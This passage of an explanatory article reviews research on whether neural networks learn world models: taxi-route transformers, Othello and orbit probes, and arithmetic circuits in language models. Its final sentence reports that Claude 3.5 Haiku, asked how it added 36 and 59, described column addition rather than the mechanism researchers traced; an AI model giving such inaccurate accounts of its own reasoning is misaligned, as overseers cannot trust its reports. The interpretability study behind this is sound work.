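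The researchers also found a direction in the activations that controls how much the taxi wanders. Because the network imitates random walks, its successful routes averaged 3.72 times the length of the shortest path. Adjusting this direction reduced the ratio to 1.26, but the share of rides that ended at the destination fell from 94.7% to 88.6%. Training on wandering routes had evidently given the network most of what it needed to drive efficiently.

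### Thousands of intersections in a small space

The network stores its intersections in superposition. It has 1,600 activations at each position in the sequence, but 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among the 4,516 intersection directions. At most 244 directions can be at right angles to one another in 244 dimensions, so many intersections have to overlap. An intersection's direction is on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. When the network represents one intersection strongly, the overlapping ones also become partly active.

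Let w be the strength of the correct intersection's signal and c the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of a wrong intersection. The overlap alone gives the wrong intersection a signal of c × w. It overtakes the correct one if noise, meaning the remaining variation in the same space, favours it by more than

(1 − c) × w.

Suppose c is 0.38, which is typical of the confusions that led to illegal turns. If w is 509, the strength to which Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals, noise has to make up a gap of 316. If w falls to 244, the gap is only 151. With more than 4,000 wrong intersections, noise will occasionally be large enough to close that smaller gap for one of them.

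Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because the network tends to place intersections with the same legal turns close together, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns. For 91% of the intersections, the direction was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other. If the taxi is at a corner where it can go north or east, and the network confuses that corner with another where the same turns are legal, the next turn will still be legal. The earlier positions can then correct the mistake. On the long rides used to draw the map, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal at 1.5% of steps, and the correct one became strongest again within five moves in about two thirds of cases.

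Networks trained on other tasks also group states by their legal next tokens. Beckmann and colleagues tracked how this grouping develops by training a smaller network on random walks for 300,000 steps. The network learned which turns were legal before it learned which intersection the taxi was at. After 3,000 steps, they could read the exact set of legal turns from the network for 98% of intersections, but could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections themselves.

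We would expect this order from next-token training, since confusing two corners with the same legal turns usually adds little to the loss. The precision gained later greatly improved long rides. After 10,000 steps, the network represented the legal turns correctly for 99% of intersections, yet more than half of its long rides still included an illegal turn, compared with 5% by the end of training.

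### Where the illegal turns come from

The rides used to draw the false map were much harder than the training routes. Their start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. In this "stress test", as Beckmann and colleagues call it, the large network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides.

More than half of these rides went wrong when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 5.4% of the stress test but only 0.1% of the training distribution. The position signal was unusually weak in these situations, and the noise grew as rides got longer.

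In 25% of the illegal turns, an overlapping but wrong intersection had the strongest signal. In another 24%, the correct intersection still had the strongest signal, but weaker signals from wrong ones together made an illegal turn likely. In 29%, the position signal had almost collapsed. Another 16% happened late in long rides, when a signal that normally makes the network stop had become active and the noise was especially high.

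Removing the noise but keeping the correct position signal cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. A wrong map can't easily explain this, because if the false streets were part of the map, a clearer signal of the taxi's position would not make the turns legal.

Detours led to the same kind of failure. Three quarters of the time, the researchers replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability, until the taxi had just enough moves left to reach its destination. The network made an illegal turn on 25.6% of these rides. A single forced turn weakened the position signal no more than a turn the network had chosen. But the forced turns usually pointed away from the destination, so repeated detours left the taxi far from it after many moves, which rarely happened in training.

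The compression scores also measured something other than position. Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed the compression test. They then took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 for destinations up to 4 moves away and 0.167 for destinations at least 61 moves away, but they could still read the shared intersection after both routes in 99.8% of all cases.

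The continuations became longer and took the taxi into unfamiliar situations, and illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand moves. At the higher rate, about half of all 85-move continuations would contain an illegal turn, and few pairs could therefore pass with all 30 continuations.

A low compression score is therefore weak evidence that a network represents two routes to the same place as different places. A high score can also be misleading, because two routes can pass the test by leading to the same wrong continuations. After only 200 training steps, the smaller network scored 0.404, even though 98% of its long rides included an illegal turn.

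The network trained on random walks has an accurate map in its activations and uses it, so the evidence does not fit Vafa and colleagues' description of its world model as incoherent. The network does still fail by their definition, which judges recovery of the map by the network's output. And a user who needs directions will care more about its illegal turns than about its map.

### An incomplete repair

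If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should prevent them. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the correct intersection to the activations at layer 11. The share of stress-test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success under detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691.

The repair prevented about two thirds of the failures in the stress test, but only a quarter of those under detours and a third of those in compression. It didn't remove the noise, and some detour rides failed because the network stopped in the wrong place. A faulty position signal is one cause of the failures, but the experiment doesn't rule out others.

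The position signal also depends on the destination. When the researchers changed only the destination in the prompt, from a nearby intersection to a distant one, the signal weakened in 87% of cases, although the taxi had not moved. They suspect that the network learned this adjustment but do not know what it is for.

The reanalysis has not been peer reviewed, and it examines only one large network closely. The network's world is also unusually simple, with a fixed number of places, and the same turn from the same place always leads to the same result. Beckmann and colleagues leave open what a network would need in more complicated settings.

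### Networks trained on efficient routes

The original verdict may still hold for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths and 17.1% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths. Their probes for where each turn leads were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time. On routes with detours, the two networks almost never reached their destination. Both still had a working goal compass, so they could represent the general direction of the destination without an accurate map of the streets in between.

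These low figures depend partly on how the researchers read the position. In a separate experiment on the network trained on shortest paths, their usual method identified the current intersection 53.9% of the time, while a trained linear probe identified it 92.3% of the time. But editing the activations along the probe's directions made the network choose the turn for the new position only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the usual method. Much of the position information the probe finds may therefore have little effect on the output, like the idle activation in the lamp example.

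A network trained on shortest paths gains little from learning the whole map. The data contain only one route for each pair of start and destination, so the network never has to recover from a wrong turn. Random walks reach the same intersection by many routes, and a network that tracks the taxi's position can apply what it has learned about that intersection whichever route the taxi took.

The amount of training does not easily explain the difference. The network trained on noisy shortest paths processed about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, compared with 4.7 billion for the large network trained on random walks. The random walks contained more distinct routes, so this comparison does not completely separate variety from quantity. But it is more informative than the one between the two Othello networks, and it suggests that variety matters more than quantity.

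### Training a network to predict its next state

Another way to encourage a faithful model is to change the training objective. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer together with a much smaller network. The small network receives the transformer's final activations h_t and the next token x_{t+1}, and predicts the transformer's next activations, h_{t+1}. The training loss is

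L = L_token + λ₁L_state + λ₂L_KL.

L_token is the usual next-token loss, and L_state is the error in the predicted activations. L_KL is the divergence between the token probabilities computed from the predicted activations and those computed from the real ones. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two extra terms. The transformer can run without the small network after training.

For a taxi, this means the activations before a turn north, together with the token "N", should be enough to determine the activations after it. Ordinary next-token training does not require this.

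Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions of the next token and the next activations are both exact, its activations h_t are a belief state, meaning they contain everything in the past that is useful for predicting the rest of the sequence. In the proof, h_t gives the probabilities of the next token, and h_t and that token give h_{t+1}, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end of the sequence.

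The networks trained on the same random walks, but for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance had not leveled off after one. When random detours replaced three quarters of the turns, 85% of rides were valid with ordinary training and 95% with the new objective. Compression was 0.65 with ordinary training and 0.71 with the new objective, which also made the activations more compact, reducing their effective dimension from 160 to 53.

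However, a network trained to predict several upcoming turns at once also scored 95% under detours and had an effective dimension of 58, though its compression score was only 0.64. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training the network to predict further ahead, rather than from predicting activations in particular. Teoh and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so the differences in compression may not be reliable.

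Longer training may have mattered as much as the objective. Even with ordinary next-token training, their network did better than the large one that Vafa and colleagues trained for a single pass. That large network scored 0.50 on compression and 74% under the same rate of random detours. The longer-trained network was also narrower, with 384 activations per position instead of 1,600. Some of the failures in the original study may therefore reflect too little training.

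Beckmann and colleagues compared the internal representations of these networks. The ordinary network already represented the intersections faithfully, with 99.7% reliably identifiable. The new objective raised the accuracy of the street probes from 81.9% to 94.8% and reduced the share of steps at which a wrong intersection had the strongest signal from 0.56% to 0.24%. Success under their harsher detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%, so the objective seems to improve the representation of the streets more than the driving.

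The small network may have learned a more general procedure than the transformer it was trained with. Teoh and colleagues tested both on tracking successive rearrangements of five objects. After training on sequences of 12 rearrangements, the two-layer transformer failed on longer ones. The small network, which took only its starting activations from the transformer and then updated them one step at a time, was still more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36.

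The gains were much smaller on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The best version with the new objective averaged 59.2% on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training. Its next-token loss was about 0.03 nats per token higher, so pushing the model towards a more compact state made its predictions slightly worse.

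## Planetary orbits: predicting motion without the law of gravitation

In the early 1600s the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and that each planet speeds up as it gets closer to the Sun. His laws predict a planet's position without using forces. Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of gravitation that also explains tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits learns only something like Kepler's laws or also Newton's law of gravitation.

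The taxi tests covered routes, the task those networks had trained on. This study instead tested how a network learns a new task. The researchers fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained it a little further, on so few examples of the new task that many different rules would fit them. The rule it learns reveals its inductive bias. If the network has a model of the process, it should tend to learn rules that depend on the state, much as a physicist who knows Newton's laws can work out a star's mass from a few measurements. Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe, although it does not read the network's activations.

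### Respecting and distinguishing states

The simplest system they studied is a row of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares it to a row of lily pads. A frog starts on the leftmost pad and calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. The network receives only these calls, and the state is the pad the frog is on.

To make a new task, the researchers label each pad 0 or 1 at random. They fine-tune the network on 100 records of calls, each with the label of the pad where it ends, and then have it predict the labels of other records. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the same trained network each time. They check only whether the answers depend on the pad, not whether they are right, because the examples may not determine every label.

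Let φ(x) be the state after record x, and m(x) the network's answer to x after fine-tuning. The first score compares records that end in the same state, and the second compares records that end in different states:

respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing state = P( m(x) ≠ m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

Suppose a network gives these answers to three records on four tasks:

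| Record | Final pad | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, left, right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| stay, right, stay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, right, stay | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two records end on the same pad, and the network's answers for them agree on three of the four tasks, so it scores 0.75 for respecting state. The third record ends on a different pad. The network's answers for it differ from those for the first record on one task and from those for the second on two, so it scores 3/8 for distinguishing state.

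Even a perfect learner would score only about 0.5 for distinguishing state, because two pads receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network needs to do well on both, because one that always outputs 1 respects state perfectly but never distinguishes two states.

### Lily pads and Othello boards

The researchers trained five kinds of network, a transformer and four recurrent or similar designs, on the frog's calls and on Othello games. With five pads, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, and in Othello it was legal more than 99% of the time.

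The probe scores were high with two pads but fell as the researchers added more. With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. The best network, a recurrent design called an LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer scored lowest throughout, which fits the earlier point that transformers have less need to summarise the past.

In Othello the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with the same architecture but no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved either score. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks do not rely on the board when they learn new tasks.

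This is surprising, because other researchers had found an accurate board in such a network and changed its moves by editing that board. The random labels may explain part of the conflict. A network that represents the contents of each square will tend to give similar answers for boards that share most of their discs, but these tasks assign unrelated labels to boards that differ by a single disc. Such a network could score poorly for distinguishing state even if its board were perfect. The test also covered only openings of up to ten moves. But neither point explains why the networks often gave different answers for the same board. They may have used other information in the activations, such as the order of the moves.

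The researchers also fine-tuned the networks on more natural questions about the board. On whether black or white had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello moves was correct 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. On whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, the trained transformer was correct 96.5% of the time and the untrained one 85.5%. Predicting moves had evidently taught the transformer a good deal about the board that it could apply to new tasks, although its probe scores had not improved.

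Vafa and colleagues nevertheless claim that networks with better probe scores did better on such questions. They combine the two scores into one number, respecting / (1 − distinguishing), and report the sizes of its correlations with accuracy on three questions (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96) but not their signs. Correlations calculated from their published scores match these sizes but are negative, so networks with a higher combined score tended to be less accurate.

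Much of this comes from one untrained recurrent network. Its outputs for different boards were nearly unrelated, so it had a distinguishing score of 0.99 and by far the highest combined score, but it was worst or nearly worst on all three questions. The correlations are still negative without it. At least when combined this way, the scores are a poor guide to which networks will transfer what they have learned.

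### Grouping states by their legal moves

If the networks do not base their predictions on the state, they may group together states with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suspected this because next-token training mainly rewards a network for predicting which tokens can come next. In a row of five pads, for example, the frog can move left, move right or stay when it is on any of the three middle pads, so a network might group those three together.

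They first fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the Othello board from the moves. A Mamba network often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. We would expect some of these matches by chance, since many discs do not affect which moves are legal.

In a second, more direct test, the researchers calculated the distinguishing score separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The scores were 0.46 and 0.63 for the Othello transformer, and 0.63 and 0.71 for the transformer trained on five lily pads. On both tasks, all five kinds of network had higher scores for pairs with different legal moves, and the gap was statistically significant. The taxi network likewise placed intersections with the same legal turns close together.

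The grouping is only partial, however. A network that relied only on legal moves would score about zero on pairs with the same legal moves, and none of these networks came close to that. They kept many distinctions that are not needed to predict the next move, much as the transformers that track belief states do.

### A transformer trained on orbits

For the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of all the bodies at regular intervals. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They divided this range into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. This produced 20 billion tokens, which they used to train a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token.

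The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets usually move little between observations. A rule that predicts each planet stays where it is would score about 0.998, measured against guessing the average position of its orbit. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's for the next step, and roughly 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

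In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Because these quantities are continuous, the researchers adapted their probe. Each of the 100 new tasks was to predict a weighted sum of the state's components. They compared the fine-tuned transformer with an oracle, a simple model that received the true state as input. If the transformer generalised by state, it should have given similar outputs for two orbits whenever the oracle did. But it often gave similar outputs for orbits with very different states, and different outputs for orbits with similar states.

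They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law gives its size as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers supplied the correct forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and the transformer predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the gravitational force in about 10,000 simulated solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they did the same with an oracle that knew the true state, they recovered Newton's law from every sample.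 They concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics and applied a different law to each sample.

The researchers also tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented, and asked for the remaining values. Most answers were poor, but newer models might do better.

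### What the force test measures

The transformer failed to learn Newton's law, but the five formulas do not show that it applies a different law in each galaxy. According to the paper's appendix, each "galaxy" is a random sample of 1,000 points from the same test set. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. More likely, no short formula fits those predictions well, and the search returns a different poor fit each time.

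Force is also an awkward target for a network trained on positions. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but so is the planet's resistance to acceleration, so its mass has almost no effect on its path. A network could therefore predict every orbit accurately without representing the planets' masses. Acceleration would have been a fairer target, because it depends only on the star's mass and the planet's distance from it.

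Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem. They included two correct forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which in principle fixes the effect of the masses. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose paths do reveal both masses. The formula for that network was m₁/eʳ, which does fall with distance but is still wrong, so the planets' masses cannot be the whole explanation.

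In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.05.

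They attribute the collapse to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. After fine-tuning, the neurons that changed most carried less information about a planet's speed and its distance from the star. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It fits the five formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues say that experiment used stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The frozen probe also seems to have had more varied training data than the fine-tuned network, so we can't attribute the entire difference to fine-tuning.

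The probe did not recover Newton's law exactly either, and its average error was 24.5%. The formula fitted to its output contains a 1/r² term, but instead of multiplying that term by the masses, it adds another expression involving the distance and the star's mass. In the real solar system, the correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the predicted forces on Uranus were off by about 70%.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had learned to simulate a supernova badly. A linear probe predicted the internal energy with an average error of 140%, but full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, presumably by teaching the network the new task. Failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that a network has no model, and successful transfer doesn't prove that it had one before fine-tuning.

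### Repairing the map of space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original transformer did not learn Newton's mechanics, and they ask why. They first examine how it received positions. Each of the 7,000 position bins starts training with its own random list of 768 numbers, and these lists contain no information about which bins are adjacent, such as 3,500 and 3,501. The network has to learn how the bins are arranged in space from the orbits.

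To test how well the transformer released by Vafa and colleagues had learned a map of space, Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to its learned vectors. The probe recovered each coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. Across a range of 100 AU, the typical error is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as a set of fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can hardly work out a force that depends on distance if its map of space is this poor.

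But the transformer predicted positions far more accurately than this map would allow, so it must have had better information about distances in some other form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be nonlinear. Later layers could also improve the map. Internò and colleagues found that a linear probe decoded the force best near the end of the network, while in the early layers they needed a probe with a hidden layer.

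Liu and colleagues then measured how the map depends on the number of bins, using simpler data in which a point swings back and forth along a line. For up to 1,024 bins, the shortfall of the map from a perfect one followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Ten times as many bins therefore require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes the positions less precise.

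The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and have it output numbers too. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found out why by having such a network generate long orbits. Each prediction became part of the input for the next, so small errors built up, and the planet often fell into the star or flew off into space. Bins limit this problem by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of positions.

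Their remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while still asking for the correct next position:

L = Σ | rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀) |².

Here r is the planet's position, f is the network, ε is random noise and σ is its strength. The network learns to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs, as it must when it generates an orbit. Liu and colleagues tested this on single planets orbiting a star of fixed mass. They gave the networks 50 positions and had them generate the next 50. With the best level of noise, networks that used continuous coordinates were more accurate than the best networks that used bins, whatever the amount of training data. Without noise, the networks with continuous coordinates could be less accurate than those with bins when there was a lot of data, as in the original study.

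### A hundred positions or two

The network's predictions improved without it learning Newton's law. When it was given up to 100 past positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9, but recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. Liu and colleagues concluded that the network fits an ellipse to those positions and continues along the curve.

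Newton's method doesn't need such a long record. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + Δt² × a,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the star.

For example, a planet might follow a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the acceleration at that distance is also 1. In one time step of 0.2, the value Liu and colleagues used, it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line for another step would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts it by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

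Liu and colleagues therefore trained a network that saw only the last two positions. The probe now recovered the force better than the ellipse, reversing the earlier result. Its R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation. At context lengths in between, the probe recovered the ellipse gradually better and the force gradually worse as the network saw more positions.

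However, the networks with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. A network given two positions has to estimate the planet's velocity from the difference between them, so an error of 0.01 in one position changes the estimate by 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, or 5% in the example above. A network given 100 positions can average out such errors.

In this experiment, the network with the more mechanistic representation therefore made worse predictions. Training that rewards only accuracy would favour the ellipse whenever a long record is available. Liu and colleagues got a network to represent the force by withholding the information that made the ellipse useful.

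### Does Kepler's geometry count as a world model?

Liu and colleagues call both networks world models, but argue that only the Newtonian one captures the mechanism behind the data. They describe fitting curves to past positions as "effectively memorizing the training distribution". This is too harsh, because the network with the long context fitted ellipses to orbits it had never seen. A few numbers describe each ellipse, and together with the planet's position and Kepler's rule for its speed, they determine all of the planet's future motion.

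Freeborn uses a different criterion, illustrated by two versions of a machine that predicts where Mars will appear in the sky. One fits smooth curves to the recorded angles. The other calculates the positions of Earth and Mars on their elliptical orbits and derives the angles from those positions. For Freeborn, the second has a model of the arrangement that produces the observations, even though it contains no forces. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) similarly treats Kepler's laws as real understanding because they compress many observations into a few regularities. It treats Newton's laws as a deeper form of understanding.

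Kepler's geometry also meets the definition of a world model used here, provided the network uses it to make its predictions. It is even a complete model of the process that generated the orbit data, because Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other and calculated each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A network would therefore lose no accuracy on this data by knowing only Kepler's laws.

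The two kinds of model would make different predictions if something disturbed the orbit. If a spacecraft fired its engine or another star passed by, the old ellipse would no longer predict the path, but Newton's law would still apply once we included the new force. This is the difference between Mitchell's orrery and her gravitational simulator. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope much better with radically new situations. Their network trained on one planet and a star of fixed mass, so it could not learn how the force changes with the star's mass.

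The two descriptions are also closer than the names suggest. For a star of known mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse. In the units of the example above, the ellipse's longest radius A satisfies

1/A = 2/r − v²,

where v is the planet's speed. At a distance of 1, a planet moving at speed 1 has A = 1, and one moving at speed 1.2 at the same distance has A = 1.79. The position alone determines the acceleration. Either network could therefore have enough information to calculate both the force and the ellipse. The probes show which of the two it stores in a form that a weighted sum can read, which need not be the one it uses.

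### Is the force that a probe reads a force the network uses?

Liu and colleagues used only linear probes and did not edit the activations, so they could not show that the network calculates its predictions from the force. Part of their result may follow from accurate prediction alone. Rearranging the equation for the next position gives

a ≈ (rₜ₊₁ − 2rₜ + rₜ₋₁) / Δt².

This is a weighted sum of three positions. If the activations contain the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the third, a linear probe can recover both components of the acceleration, however the network arrived at its prediction, even if it only stores the right next position for every pair of inputs. Liu and colleagues also read the overall size of the force from the activations, which this argument does not cover because the size is not a weighted sum of the components.

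A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to training. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026), four of six untrained networks exceeded the threshold its researchers had previously used as evidence that a network had learned a physical quantity.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested directly whether networks use the physical quantities that probes can read. They trained networks to predict the next state of a physical system and fitted a linear probe for a conserved quantity, such as energy. They then replaced the value along the probe's direction with the value from another state and measured how strongly the change in the output correlated with the change in energy. The correlation is near 1 if the output depends on the represented energy and near 0 if it doesn't.

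For a pendulum, the probe recovered the energy perfectly, but the correlation was −0.01. For a planet moving under an inverse-square force, the probe's R² was 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02. When Liao and Cao attached a new output trained to give the conserved quantity or an equivalent, editing the same direction did change that output. This is less surprising, since they had trained the output to depend on the quantity.

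The next state follows from the current position and velocity, so a network that has both would not predict better by calculating the energy as well. But any accurate prediction has to include the effect of force. The pendulum result is therefore a good reason to distrust probes in general, but it does not show that the force represented in Liu and colleagues' network is unused.

Editing the force would not easily settle the matter either. Liao and Cao warn that when a quantity is nearly a weighted sum of the outputs, editing it moves the outputs for purely algebraic reasons. They found this with momentum and excluded it from their clear cases. The components of the force are close to this case, because the predicted position contains them directly. Editing the represented distance from the star while leaving the planet's velocity alone would be more informative. If the network calculates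 gravity from that distance, doubling the distance should make the predicted path bend a quarter as much.

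## Arithmetic in language models: sums from many partial rules

The orbit results are hard to judge because a network could reasonably learn either Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces from orbits. Addition is easier to judge because it has a well-known exact procedure. Column addition works from right to left, and each column adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. A table with 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries covers every possible column, whatever the length of the numbers. A language model that had learned this table and always applied it correctly would make no mistakes, so departures from the procedure are easy to notice.

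### Locating the neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for an arithmetic algorithm in four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. The models had no extra training in arithmetic and had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with a single token, so they could not write out any working. Llama 3 has a separate token for every number up to 999, so the input doesn't show that 226 ends in 6. The model has to learn this from its training text.

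The researchers looked for the parts of the model that matter by running it on "226 − 68 =" while replacing one component's activations with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted a component as important if this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network produced the answer. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only from that position, starting at layer 16 of 32.

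The model still computed the answers when the researchers kept only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers and set the rest to their average activity. For each of the four operations, roughly 45% of the important neurons were important for that operation alone.

### Rules about ranges and digits

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each important neuron fires for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the tokens in that range. Other neurons respond when one of the numbers is even, when the result matches a digit pattern, or when the two numbers are equal. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers instead of directly raising the scores of answers.

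None of these rules determines the answer alone, but their contributions add up. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another adds a point to every number from 140 to 165, and a third adds a point to every number ending in 8. Then 158 gets three points, while 155 and 168 get two each. Adding these points is enough for the model to pick 158, the only number that satisfies all three rules.

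An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. This may overstate how well the rules describe the neurons, because there were many rules to choose from and a neuron counted as a match if the prompts that activated it most strongly had more than 60% overlap with those the rule predicted.

To test the rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy on prompts where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. The remaining accuracy is what we would expect if several rules support each answer, though some neurons also failed to fire on prompts where their rule applied.

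A second test removed, for each prompt, the neurons whose rules fitted its numbers and its answer. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The test confirms that these neurons produce the answer, but it is weaker evidence against an exact algorithm. If a model used one and its last step relied on neurons that each promote a group of answers, removing the neurons that promote the correct answer would be just as harmful.

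Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. But together these neurons raised the score of the correct answer slightly less.

Pythia's developers released copies of the model from throughout its training, so the researchers could check when the rules appeared. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, already depended on rules of this kind, and the model gradually acquired the rest of its final set. At each stage, the neurons that kept their rules to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rules contributed. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, or that another mechanism was replacing them.

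### A rough size and an exact last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They trained a second network to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of features that people can interpret, and followed how those features influenced one another. They found two main paths that together produce 95. On one, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

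Two different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. If the rough path narrows the sum to a range whose ends are less than 10 apart, only one number in that range can have the right last digit. For example, if "near 92" means 88 to 96, the only candidate ending in 5 is 95. A range from 87 to 97 would be too wide, because it contains two numbers ending in 7.

The rough path also has to account for the carry. If it used only the tens digits, 3 and 5, it would place the sum between 80 and 98, and a last digit of 5 would fit both 85 and 95. It needs a more precise estimate of each number. If it places the first number between 34 and 38 and the second between 57 and 61, the sum is between 91 and 99, and only 95 ends in 5.

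This scheme can be exact for every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. If we divide the numbers into 20 blocks of five, 400 rules cover all pairs of blocks and another 100 cover all pairs of last digits, so 500 rules replace a list of 10,000 sums. But for numbers up to 999, the same scheme would need 40,000 rules for pairs of blocks, while column addition would still need only its 200 entries. A network could avoid the large table by estimating the size of the answer with a weighted sum, but its error would have to stay below 5 even for answers close to 2,000.

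A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5, whereas the rule for A4 in Othello is sometimes wrong. The arithmetic rule is partial because it gives only the last digit, and combining it with a good enough estimate of the sum gives the right answer every time.

The researchers checked the two paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the feature for the 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and they warned against reading too much into such results. When asked how it got 95, the model described column addition, including carrying the 1, which was not what the researchers had traced.

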